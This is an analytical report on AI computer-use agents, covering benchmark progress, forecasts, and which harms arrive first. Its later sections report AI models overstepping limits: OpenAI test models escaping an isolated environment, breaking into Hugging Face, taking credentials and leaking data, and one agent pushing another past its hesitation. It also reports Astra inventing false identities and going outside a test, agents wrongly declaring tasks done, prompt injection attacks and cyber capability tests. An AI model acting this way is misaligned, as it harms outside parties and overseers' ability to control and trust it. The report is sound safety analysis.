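CUA-Gym trained two models on about a third of its tasks. The smaller model's score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 54.5% to 62.1%, and the larger model's rose from 62.2% to 72.6%. In a separate comparison of training on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, models did better with more tasks, and the improvement hadn't levelled off at 12,000.

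The models also learned to send several actions in one turn, though the training didn't directly target this. Doing so shortened their runs by 33% to 45% without lowering performance. They grouped predictable sequences, such as opening a menu and choosing an export format, but not actions whose results they needed to see before continuing.

The two models improved much less on unfamiliar websites, gaining 3.7 and 2.0 percentage points on WebArena, whose sites were not among the imitations. The imitations also leave out slow networks, login procedures and rare server failures. As in OSWorld, the grader checks only the final state, so an agent loses no marks for deleting a document and recreating it. The team ran each of its largest experiments only once because of the cost.

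### What each explanation predicted

The best score on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 18.9% to 92.7% in less than two years. If ancient perceptual skills were the main obstacle, we would expect slow progress, especially in finding and clicking things. The rapid improvement counts heavily against the simple version of Moravec's argument, but less against Erdil's, in which large amounts of training data can make up for worse algorithms. The remaining failures on moving targets fit the evolutionary account, but the delay between a screenshot and a click explains them at least as well.

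Yu Su expected agents that partly worked but fell short of real autonomy for years. Short tasks improved much faster than this account suggests, while long workflows fit it better. The clearest comparison comes from *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a project of Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab. Their agent gets only screenshots and uses only the mouse and keyboard, and so did the other models in their tests:

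| Test | Qwen3.7 | Qwen-CUA | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified, short desktop tasks | 73.3% | 86.2% | 78.7% | 83.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0, strict completion | 2.5% | 18.5% | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ScienceBoard, research software | 35.5% | 64.5% | 65.1% | 66.8% |
| WebArena, websites | 46.2% | 64.2% | 68.9% | 65.6% |

A single model did well across many programs, although Yu Su had expected reliable agents to be made of separate, adaptable parts. The model still failed more than four-fifths of the long workflows. XLANG Lab also maintains OSWorld, so the results on the other two benchmarks are evidence that the skill isn't limited to one test.

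If agents lagged at operating screens because they lacked data and practice, we would expect them to catch up once someone supplied both. Qwen-CUA fits that prediction. Its team built about 40,000 automatically checked tasks, ran them on a system with access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors, and collected demonstrations from people using ordinary and professional software. Qwen-CUA outscored the team's earlier model, Qwen3.7, on all eight benchmarks.

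It is harder to say whether the examples or the practice mattered more. In the last round of training, reinforcement learning raised Qwen-CUA's score on held-out tasks only from 0.734 to 0.770. Most of its ability came from the underlying model and from demonstrations by people and stronger models. But practice environments can also supply demonstrations, because developers save successful attempts and train later models on them. *CUA-Gym*'s gains of 8 to 10 points are clearer evidence for practice because they are measured from each model's own starting point, but they are small beside the overall rise from 12% to the high 80s. Models' vision and reasoning improved over the same period, and the leading companies publish little about their training, so outsiders cannot tell precisely how much each factor contributed.

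Another result from *Qwen-CUA* suggests that training matters more than whether a task involves a screen or text. When the team gave its agent a command line as well as the screen for a set of personal office tasks, the agent took fewer turns, but its score fell from 58.7% to 55.1%. Qwen3.7's score fell from 51.6% to 41.8%. If screens were simply harder for models than text, adding the command line should have helped. The team thinks the models hadn't yet learned when to switch between the screen and the command line.

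The practice explanation is also close to Narayanan's view. Narayanan suggests that AI may be limited by a lack of verifiers, which are fast and accurate ways to tell good work from bad, and that which tasks people call easy or hard often reflects what researchers choose to work on. On this view, interface skill came later mainly because developers took longer to build verifiers for it, partly because they were working on mathematics and code.

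This also helps explain why long office workflows are improving later than short tasks. It is easy to check whether a file has the right name, but much harder to check whether an agent chose the groceries a particular person would have wanted. The Qwen-CUA team trains for this with a simulated user who has some missing facts and reveals them only if the agent asks. This can teach an agent to ask questions, but the simulated user has only the facts the designers thought to include.

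## What forecasters expected and what happened

Several people besides Yu Su made dated predictions in 2025 about how quickly computer use would improve, so we can check them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI surpasses people at every task during 2027, included target scores on OSWorld, the benchmark of short desktop tasks. A few months before it came out, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results. In another article from 2025, Epoch AI asked why AI hadn't automated even ten-minute tasks.

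The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, for dates in a May 2025 interview, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* The following month, he bet against them in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). The journalist Timothy B. Lee tested three agents that June and doubted that people would want them in *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end* (Lee, 2025).

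| Forecast | Made | Reasoning | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median answer: 60% on OSWorld by the end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | Some saw an engineering problem, others a weakness in vision | 72.6% |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues: 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025 | April 2025 | Straight-line trends | An agent passed 65% in early October 2025 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues: 80% on OSWorld, in public by early 2026 | April 2025 | Straight-line trends | A public model reached 80.4% in April 2026 |
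| Epoch AI: above 85% on OSWorld by the end of 2025 | Mid-2025 | None given | 72.6%; models reached 85% by June 2026 |
| Douglas: photo edits and flight booking by May 2026, reliable expense reports by the end of 2026 | May 2025 | Screens are much like code, but slightly harder to practise on | Strong scores on short tasks, errors on a long expense claim |
| Patel: no agent that reliably does taxes by the end of 2026 | June 2025 | Slow practice, little data, ideas that take years to work | OpenAI demonstrated the last step, filling in the form |
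| Lee: agents will improve but won't take off | June 2025 | Users gain little | Agents improved, but most people still weren't using them in September 2026 |

### A benchmark that changed before the deadline

*AI 2027* forecast a score of 65%, compared with 38% for OpenAI's Operator agent at the time and about 70% for a skilled non-expert. It forecast 80% for Agent-1, a fictional model that a company finishes training in late 2025 and releases in early 2026. Readers tracking the scenario have assigned months to these forecasts: August 2025 for 65%, December 2025 for 80% inside the company, and April 2026 for 80% in public.

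The first forecast looked more accurate on the new version of the test than on the original. In mid-2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, a forum post, gave the best score on the original OSWorld as 45.2%, 20 points below the forecast. In July, XLANG relaunched the benchmark after about ten people had spent two months repairing it, and the best system on the new version scored 60.8%. That autumn, another post, *Checking in on AI-2027*, used the new scores and found the predictions late "by weeks, not months". Its author had at first overlooked the change of version, and later argued that the two were interchangeable. They probably aren't fully interchangeable, since the repairs should have raised scores. Strictly speaking, the forecast was about the original version, which XLANG had replaced by August.

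On the new version, an agent built on GPT-5 passed 65% on 3 October, using a method that makes ten attempts at each task and selects one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working alone, had scored 61.4% a few days earlier. The result took six months instead of the predicted four, so progress ran at about two-thirds of the forecast pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimates a similar pace, roughly 65% of that forecast, across the scenario's measurable predictions.

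The 80% forecast was more accurate. gentic.news' *State of AI · 2026* (2026) lists Holo3, a small model that H Company built for computer use, at 80.4% in April 2026. Agent-1, by contrast, was supposed to be a general model that could also match a top professional team at hacking. But three of Anthropic's general models had reached 85% by June, so even if only general models count, the forecast was only about two months late. Nobody outside the companies can check what their private models scored in December.

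Respondents to AI Digest's survey underestimated AI's progress in computer use, which looked like its weak point in 2025, and overestimated its progress in coding. The best score on a computer-use benchmark was 24.5% when they made their forecasts, and they expected it to reach 60% by the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives the result as 72.6%, corrected from 66.3%. Many respondents had allowed for a score that high, as about 86% of the 127 valid 80% ranges included the result. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the median forecast was 88% and the best model reached 80.9%. The respondents weren't sceptics about AI, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

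Respondents with high forecasts tended to see OSWorld as an engineering problem that more effort would solve. Those with low forecasts thought it needed visual skills that language models lacked. Epoch AI considers the second argument overstated, because agents can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface. Some of the pessimists may have correctly judged how poorly models read screens but overestimated how much the test depended on reading them.

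Extending the trend worked well for short tasks, and the two dates in *AI 2027* were off by about two months at most. Epoch AI's guess of more than 85% by the end of 2025 was about six months too early.

### When an agent will do the taxes

In the May interview, Patel asked whether an agent would be able to apply three effects to a photo in Photoshop within a year. Douglas replied, "Totally," and gave the same answer for booking flights. Douglas was less confident about taxes, and thought an agent would be able to click through tax software by May 2026 but might well miss something. Douglas said agents would "absolutely" do company expense reports by the end of 2026, but expected them to do taxes only if someone at one of the labs cared enough to train them for it. Bricken pointed out that an agent would need access to all of a person's accounts, which is a lot of trouble for a job done once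 a year.

Patel's essay made their forecast sound firmer. In its version, by the end of 2026 you could tell an agent to do your taxes, and it would search your email, shopping orders and messages, chase people for missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and file the return. Patel gave three reasons to bet against this:

- Practice on long tasks is slow, because an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded.
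- There was no large collection of recorded computer use to train on.
- Even simple ideas take a long time to get working. Two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, although training a model on problems with checkable answers sounds straightforward.

The second reason, a lack of data, has held up worst as a prediction. Patel considered that models might write millions of toy interfaces and practise on those, but expected the details to take a long time to work out. By 2026, projects such as CUA-Gym were using coding agents to build tens of thousands of practice tasks. Data was scarce in June 2025, but companies could make it once they decided it was worth the money.

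Douglas had expected something like this. In the interview, he saw no fundamental difference between computer use and software engineering, except that practice with clear feedback was slightly harder to set up for computer use. He said labs had put more people on coding because it was more valuable, and their researchers cared more about a model that could beat them in a mathematics contest than one that could build a better spreadsheet.

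Even so, Patel will probably win the bet. In June 2026, an agent still made mistakes on the expense-claim task in OSWorld 2.0. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its demonstrations included filling in a Form 1040, the main US income tax return, but that is only the last step of the job Patel described. Someone first has to find the receipts and decide which expenses count. Patel had also predicted impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027 from models that couldn't yet handle a week-long project. The essay gives even odds that by 2028 an agent will do a small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week.

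Douglas better explained why agents would improve, but Patel was more realistic about when. Patel's point about slow practice has also held up, since agents still fail most on long workflows.

That October, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave Patel a longer list of what agents lacked. He said they "just don't work" because they lack intelligence, can't handle enough kinds of input, can't use computers and don't keep learning (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thought fixing this would take about a decade. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that many of these problems, especially the details of computer use, looked like they could be solved quickly.

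Mowshowitz's forecast came true within a year for short tasks. But Karpathy was asking when an agent could take over work from an employee or an intern, which OSWorld doesn't measure. Ege Erdil, who wrote about Moravec's paradox, told Patel in an interview that he expected an AI that could replace a remote worker around 2045, an even later date than Karpathy's.

### Good scores without reliable work

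In an article on ten-minute tasks, Epoch AI asked why people were still writing their own emails when METR had found that the best models could do hour-long software tasks about half the time. Its first explanation was that time horizons differ enormously between fields. On OSWorld's two-minute tasks, for example, the best agents were scoring only a little over 40%.

The second was reliability. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cut the software horizon from an hour to about 15 minutes. Extending the same curve to 99% divides the 50% horizon by roughly 100, to less than a minute. Epoch AI warns that such extreme estimates are unreliable, but they show how much a 50% horizon can overstate what an agent can do reliably. By the same rule, Claude Fable 5.1's estimated 65-minute horizon on screen tasks would shrink to about 40 seconds at 99% success.

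The third explanation was that real tasks depend on context. To answer an email about a job, an agent has to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free to talk. Access to a calendar provides some of this information. But if the reply depends on what two people said over lunch, the agent would need a record of that conversation.

The 85% forecast appeared in a footnote to the same article. Epoch AI expected agents to approach the maximum score on OSWorld within months and still thought many short tasks would remain unautomated. Agents reached the forecast score later than expected, but the broader argument has held up, especially on reliability and context.

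Operator did best of the three agents in Lee's test, but it was still unreliable. Lee gave it a photographed shopping list and asked it to order the 16 ticked items. Operator included several unticked items, left out the Cheerios and read "(5)" beside the bananas as 15. After corrections, it put 13 of the 16 items in the online basket. A second attempt took more than 30 minutes and several interventions, while Lee needed less than four minutes to place the order by hand.

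Despite the article's title, Lee expected developers to fix these flaws, but predicted that people still wouldn't use such agents much because they would find them a clumsy way to reach a website they could already use. This was right for 2025, and *AI 2027* had also predicted that agents would struggle to find users. In September 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) noted that computer use was still not a mainstream part of most people's work. Lee's reason may not last, though. Shoppers gain nothing from an agent that takes eight times as long as they do, but they might well use one that gets the order right while they do something else.

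The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted whether AI agents could do whole jobs, as well as their time horizon on software tasks. In January 2026, Cotra gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year an agent could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, food and budget. Cotra gave a 20% chance for a wedding with 100 guests. Cotra reviewed the forecasts that August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

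It was unclear whether AI could organize a party. Every component seemed to be there, but Cotra couldn't point to an agent that had organized one, perhaps because a party isn't worth the trouble of setting up an agent. Organizing a wedding was "very clearly far" off, since the market for such a service is obvious and Cotra would have heard of one. AI was well ahead of Cotra's forecasts in mathematics and roughly on track in logistics. A public model had reached 80% on OSWorld four months earlier.

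### Is computer use "solved"?

The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 turned this into a public dispute. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented Astra as a model that could work across ordinary software without a special connection to each program. *GPT-6 Astra and the Fourth Exponential* (Kim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that computer use had "crossed the qualitative threshold" and that Astra could do "anything a human can do with a computer without an API".

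Some early users broadly agreed. A year earlier, Kim had found OpenAI's agent too slow and clumsy, but Astra easily handled Kim's basic financial spreadsheets. Furze concluded in *Computer Using AI is Solved* (2026) that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had solved computer use "for the most part". Furze, a consultant who writes about AI in education, regularly uses an agent to manage a website and update course materials.

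The best evidence on the other side is OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026), published a month after the launch, which announced a project with a maker of contract-management software. OpenAI said its next goal was to make agents better at using specialised software to solve complex business problems. It was still exploring how to train models to follow a company's rules, carry out multi-step workflows and check their work against the original request.

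Results for Fable 5.1 also vary widely between tests. *GPT-6，“强拆”App的墙*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, lists a partial score of 77.9% on OSWorld 2.0 but only 31.4% on AutomationBench, another test of agents. The article still argues that computer use has become practical, partly because the previous model scored 17.1% on AutomationBench.

Brockman's claim is mainly that an agent that can see a screen and click accurately no longer needs a program's developer to build a separate way for it to access the program. Astra's scores for finding controls support that. OpenAI's contracting project is about finishing a job correctly without explicit rules. "Solved" fairly describes short tasks in common software, where the best agents now match or beat the people researchers tested, but not long workflows, where even the best agents still often get something wrong.

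The difference matters more now because, as Furze points out, developers design agents to work directly on people's own machines, whereas the first version of Claude's computer use ran only inside a virtual computer with a few programs.

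## Which dangers arrive first when skills are uneven

The harm an agent might do on someone's own computer depends partly on what it is good at. In 2025, the strongest models could write working software but often failed to fill in a form. If that gap mattered for safety, some kinds of harm should have become possible well before others.

### The scarcest-skill argument

The reasoning has three premises:

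1. Each kind of harm requires a certain set of skills.
2. An AI system can't cause the harm until it has all of them, so the skill it acquires last sets the date.
3. Models became good at text and code before they became good at operating screens.

It follows that harms done through text and code should come first, and harms that require ordinary applications later. If a model becomes good enough at skill *i* at time *t*ᵢ, the harm becomes possible at time

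*T* = max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

| Harm | Knowledge and reasoning required | Interface skill required | Predicted timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software intrusion | Finding and exploiting flaws, planning over many steps | Little, because most of the work is code and commands | Early |
| Expert advice to a malicious user | Specialist knowledge, troubleshooting | None, because the user acts on the advice | Early |
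| Fraud through ordinary accounts | Persuasive writing, keeping a story consistent | A good deal, across email, shops and banks | Later |
| Operation of laboratory or industrial software | Knowledge of the equipment and the process | A good deal, often in unfamiliar specialist programs | Last |
| Accidents in office work | Enough for someone to trust the agent with the job | Some, but not enough to do the job safely | As soon as people delegate |

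Accidents don't fit the pattern, because they result from skills that an agent lacks.

OpenAI reasons similarly about biological weapons. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supposes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, especially the unwritten knowledge of people who have done the work. OpenAI therefore tests whether models can troubleshoot experiments. Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning threshold on three of four such tests, in one case only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers. OpenAI treats the model as High risk in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. Someone still has to do the laboratory work, but a model that can explain why an experiment failed supplies part of the missing skill through text.

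Developers' precautions also fit the predicted order. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a weaker model handle requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, where a model can be dangerous even if it can't fill in on-screen forms.

### Cyberattacks came early

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, reports that models already showed sophisticated cyber abilities throughout 2025. That same year, the best agents only just caught up with students on two-minute screen tasks. According to foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the International AI Safety Report discussed AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical in 2025, but its 2026 edition described real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level actors.

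In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose abilities it believed could reshape cybersecurity. The company shared the model with a group of organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it to the public.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

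Two months later, none of the models compared by task length in *OSWorld 2.0* could finish the longest office workflows. The contrast is large, but the tests were scored differently, and the office test did not include Mythos Preview, which had done well on short screen tasks. AISI's simulated network also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems once it had network access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

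The scarcest-skill argument also helps explain why Mythos Preview seemed like such a large jump. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting them, where it was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

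Suppose a model finds a usable flaw 80% of the time but can exploit only 5% of the flaws it finds. It completes 4% of attacks. Finding a flaw every time would raise that only to 5%, while exploiting 60% of the flaws it finds would raise it to 48%. This may be what foxphilip means by a "dangerous threshold effect".

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, so part of the rise may reflect more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software.

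### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could attack software, with reduced safeguards and in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got online and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

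They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI (2026) also found that they had used four accounts on other services. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. It reported no effect on its own customers' data.

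A research model that OpenAI never meant to release, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and put some of Hugging Face's private test data in a public dataset.

The models attacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test, though no one had asked them to attack it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Some agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they misunderstood how OpenAI would score it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports evidence that OpenAI's training had inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour.

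The attack ran through code and network requests, so weak interface skill could not have prevented it. This fits the scarcest-skill argument, but skill alone didn't determine the date. The models had looser safeguards than usual and were working on tasks that may have been impossible. An OpenAI team had also noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't understand its significance. OpenAI believes its normal production safeguards would have prevented the break-in. The formula therefore gives the earliest date a harm could happen, and whether it happens that early depends on opportunity and supervision.

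### GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

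Astra developed working attacks 39.0% of the time on flaws made public after its training data ended, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experts also watched it break into a widely used browser and an operating system in the laboratory, without suggesting any approaches. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

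Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. Its rating is weaker evidence than the 2025 record about which dangers arrive first, because by September Astra also led OpenAI's comparison on computer use.

### When someone else can do the clicking

The main objection to the scarcest-skill argument is that the model doesn't have to supply every skill itself. A person can do the clicking, or a script can make it unnecessary. If *s*ᵢ is the time at which a substitute for skill *i* becomes available, the formula becomes:

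*T* = max over all skills of min(*t*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ)

In this example, a criminal wants to impersonate a supplier and get a company to pay a false invoice, but doesn't write the company's language well. The dates are made up to show how the two models differ.

| Skill | When the model is good enough | Substitute | When the skill is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing convincing messages | 2023 | None | 2023 |
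| Keeping a long correspondence consistent | 2024 | None | 2024 |
| Operating email and bank accounts | 2026 | The criminal | From the start |

This fraud becomes possible in 2026 under the scarcest-skill model. Under the substitution model, it becomes possible in 2024, because the criminal can copy the AI's messages into an email program.

The criminal's time still limits the scale of the fraud. If each case takes 15 minutes of clicking, one person can handle 32 in an eight-hour day. An agent that operates the accounts itself could run many more at once, so a model's weak interface skills may limit how common a fraud becomes even when they don't prevent the first case.

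Code can replace clicking too, as it did for much of GPT-5.5's work on OSWorld 2.0. Even deception may not require a screen. In AISI simulations that OpenAI describes, Astra was given a difficult hacking test and sometimes attacked outside software projects. In some of these attacks, it invented false identities to win developers' trust. It went outside the test in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Other AI models simulated all the results, and Astra often considered whether the situation was real, so it's unclear how it would behave outside a test.

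At Hugging Face, agents also made up for one another's limits. They shared discoveries and divided the work: some looked for flaws, while others looked for credentials or coordinated. A group could therefore carry out an attack that no single agent could complete.

Code and human help can't always make up for weak interface skill. Zhou and colleagues found that agents restricted to ready-made commands did worse than agents using the screen, and some programs can only be operated through the screen. A criminal must also be willing to do the clicking, so this substitute isn't available when an agent acts without anyone's knowledge. Weak interface skill delays a harm only when neither a person nor code can take over, which happens in far fewer cases than the first formula implies.

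Because of substitution, laboratory and industrial software may not belong last in the table. In AISI's first evaluation, Mythos Preview failed a simulated attack on industrial equipment because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so its ability to handle the equipment went untested. Epoch AI notes that AISI reported three successes in ten attempts for the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, given the right software tools, could design proteins without human help as well as or better than skilled people. Neither the successful attacks nor the protein design required the model to be good at clicking through a control panel.

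### Accidents from partial skill

An agent has to be able to open a program before it can delete anything in it. If it can open the program but misjudges what it is doing, it may cause an accident even without a malicious user or an unusual goal.

*OSWorld 2.0* recorded several examples. One agent uploaded a software project and exposed a secret key stored in one of its files. Another saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes free, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. A third met an unexpected prompt, repeatedly force-closed LibreOffice, and ignored warnings about recovering documents.

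The agents in these accidents could operate the computer but took too little account of what else their actions would affect. None of the accidents came from a misplaced click, so more accurate clicking alone wouldn't have prevented them.

A clumsy agent can still be dangerous. If it clicks based on an outdated view of the screen, it may hit the wrong button, which could have serious consequences on a payment page. But a very clumsy agent is likely to get stuck before it reaches that page. The risk may therefore be greatest at middling skill, when an agent can reach high-stakes steps but still makes mistakes there.

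Newer models cause fewer accidents in tests. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Without instructions on when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome 18.8% of the time and Astra 3.4%. Unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 6.8%, and destructive actions from 2.9% to zero. OpenAI designed the situations to cause mistakes, so the rates in normal use should be much lower.

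The total number of accidents also depends on how much work people delegate:

accidents = tasks delegated × accidents per task

From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the rate in OpenAI's test fell by a factor of 5.5. If the accident rate in real use fell by the same factor, the total number of accidents would still rise once people gave agents more than 5.5 times as much work. That increase is plausible, since most people had not yet used such agents at work. People may also trust a better agent with more valuable accounts, so each accident would do more damage.

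### Hostile instructions on a page

An agent has to read a web page to use it, so anyone who can add text to the page can try to give the agent orders. In an attack called prompt injection, someone places instructions in a page, email or document, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from the user. For example, an attacker might post a review on a shopping site with instructions to send the customer's address to a stranger.

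An attacker who tricks someone's AI agent doesn't need to be good at operating the victim's accounts, because the agent does that, often while logged in. The better the agent is at using a screen, the more the attacker can get it to do. For example, the attacker can trick it into making a payment only if it is able to complete one.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tried 1,810 such attacks on OpenAI's models. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks covered coding and other tools as well as computer use, so the figures don't show how much of the risk came from screens. Coding agents also read text written by strangers, so the problem existed before models could operate screens well.

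In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that came through outside content, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that 0.21% failure rate, an agent that met 1,000 equally strong attacks would have an 88% chance of failing to resist at least one, assuming the attempts were independent. Most web pages contain no such attack, but a widely used agent reads many pages.

Agents can also receive bad instructions from one another. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent recognised that it shouldn't harm outside systems and paused. Another then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. OpenAI later built a test in which an agent finds a message board full of improper requests, and revised the test repeatedly to make agents more likely to follow the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52% of the time and Astra never did.

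### Which dangers grow as agents get better at screens

The evidence is strongest for prompt injection and accidents. Researchers have measured both in tests, and both depend on agents having access to ordinary accounts, which people are more likely to grant as agents improve. The rates have fallen sharply from one model to the next, so total harm will rise only if use grows faster than the rates fall. Whether it will is uncertain, because the tests don't measure use.

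Better interface skill should make little difference to when software intrusion and expert advice become dangerous. Both were already serious concerns while agents still struggled with long office workflows. Astra's improvement in cybersecurity matters much more for intrusion than its ability to fill in a form.

The danger from industrial and laboratory software is harder to judge. OpenAI reports that Astra can work directly in specialised scientific programs, which could remove the need for a trained operator in some cases. But being able to operate a program doesn't mean a model can control a physical process, whether safely or harmfully, and AISI's industrial test was a simulation.

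The scarcest-skill argument makes its clearest prediction about fraud through ordinary accounts, because this fraud is limited by a criminal's time, and agents that can handle email, shops and banks would remove that limit. The prediction rests mostly on reasoning, since neither the Hugging Face incident nor the cyber tests involved this kind of fraud. Known cases may also be a poor guide, because a bank may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent was operating an account.

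## When a person can still catch an agent's mistakes

A payment to the wrong supplier does little damage if someone notices before the money leaves. People could often catch early computer-use agents' mistakes in time. When Lee asked OpenAI's Operator to buy groceries in June 2025, Lee could see the mistakes in the online basket before paying. Agents now make fewer mistakes like these, but their remaining mistakes are harder to catch.

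### Five conditions

To catch an agent's error, a person needs all five of these conditions to hold:

1. The error is visible, so something on the screen or in the agent's report differs from what a correct run would show.
2. The person is looking.
3. The person recognises the error.
4. There is time to act before the harm occurs.
5. The person can stop the action or undo it.

If each letter stands for the chance that one condition holds, given that the earlier ones do, the chance of catching an error is:

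*C* = *v* × *l* × *r* × *t* × *u*

Even if each condition holds 80% of the time, the person catches only about 33% of errors. If any condition never holds, the person catches none.

Three examples show how differently the conditions can fail. In the first, an agent aims for "Archive" in an email program and clicks "Delete". In the second, it submits an expense claim with the daily allowance for the wrong city. The third comes from *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), which describes a harness that works mainly through files and code. A spreadsheet cell showing a total of 1,240 may contain a formula that adds up the cells above it, or just the typed number 1,240.

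Yang and colleagues treat a screenshot as a function *f* of the computer's state *s*. The two spreadsheets are in different states, *s*₁ and *s*₂, but produce the same picture:

*f*(*s*₁) = *f*(*s*₂)

Nobody can tell from a picture of the spreadsheet whether 1,240 was typed in or calculated by a formula. The difference matters when someone later corrects a 200 to 300 in one of the cells the formula uses. The formula then gives 1,340, while the typed number stays at 1,240.

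| Condition | Misplaced click | Wrong figure in a claim | Typed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Yes, the email disappears | Yes, but it looks like any other figure | Only if someone selects the cell |
| Looking | Only if someone is watching the run | Only if someone reads the claim before it goes in | Rarely, since the total is correct |
| Recognised | Easily | Only by someone who knows or looks up the allowance | Only by someone who expects a formula |
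| Time to act | Usually, because deleted email often stays in a bin | Until the agent submits the claim | Until someone changes a figure and relies on the total |
| Can be undone | Usually | Perhaps, by asking the finance office | Easily |

The typed total is the easiest of the three to correct but probably the hardest to find, and an undo button helps only after someone has noticed a problem. The click would be much more serious if it landed on "Pay" instead of "Delete", because the fourth and fifth conditions might fail even if someone were watching closely.

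### Visible errors go first

An agent that works from screenshots sees roughly what a person watching the screen sees. If it opens the wrong email, both can see the mistake in the next screenshot. As agents get better at reading screens, they should therefore avoid or repair more of the errors that a person watching could have caught. Better screen reading helps much less with errors that leave the screen looking right.

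*OSWorld 2.0* offers some evidence for this. An AI model labeled what went wrong in four models' attempts at the 108 long office tasks, and people then verified the labels. One attempt could have several labels.

| Problem | MiniMax M3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread or missed something on the screen | 61% | 53% | 46% | 20% |
| Left a plausible or partial result that broke a requirement | 95% | 90% | 84% | 85% |
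| Stopped too early or wrongly declared the task done | 75% | 78% | 80% | 83% |

The two strongest models, on the right, misread the screen much less often than MiniMax M3. But they were only slightly less likely to leave a wrong result that looked plausible, and slightly more likely to finish without doing or checking everything.

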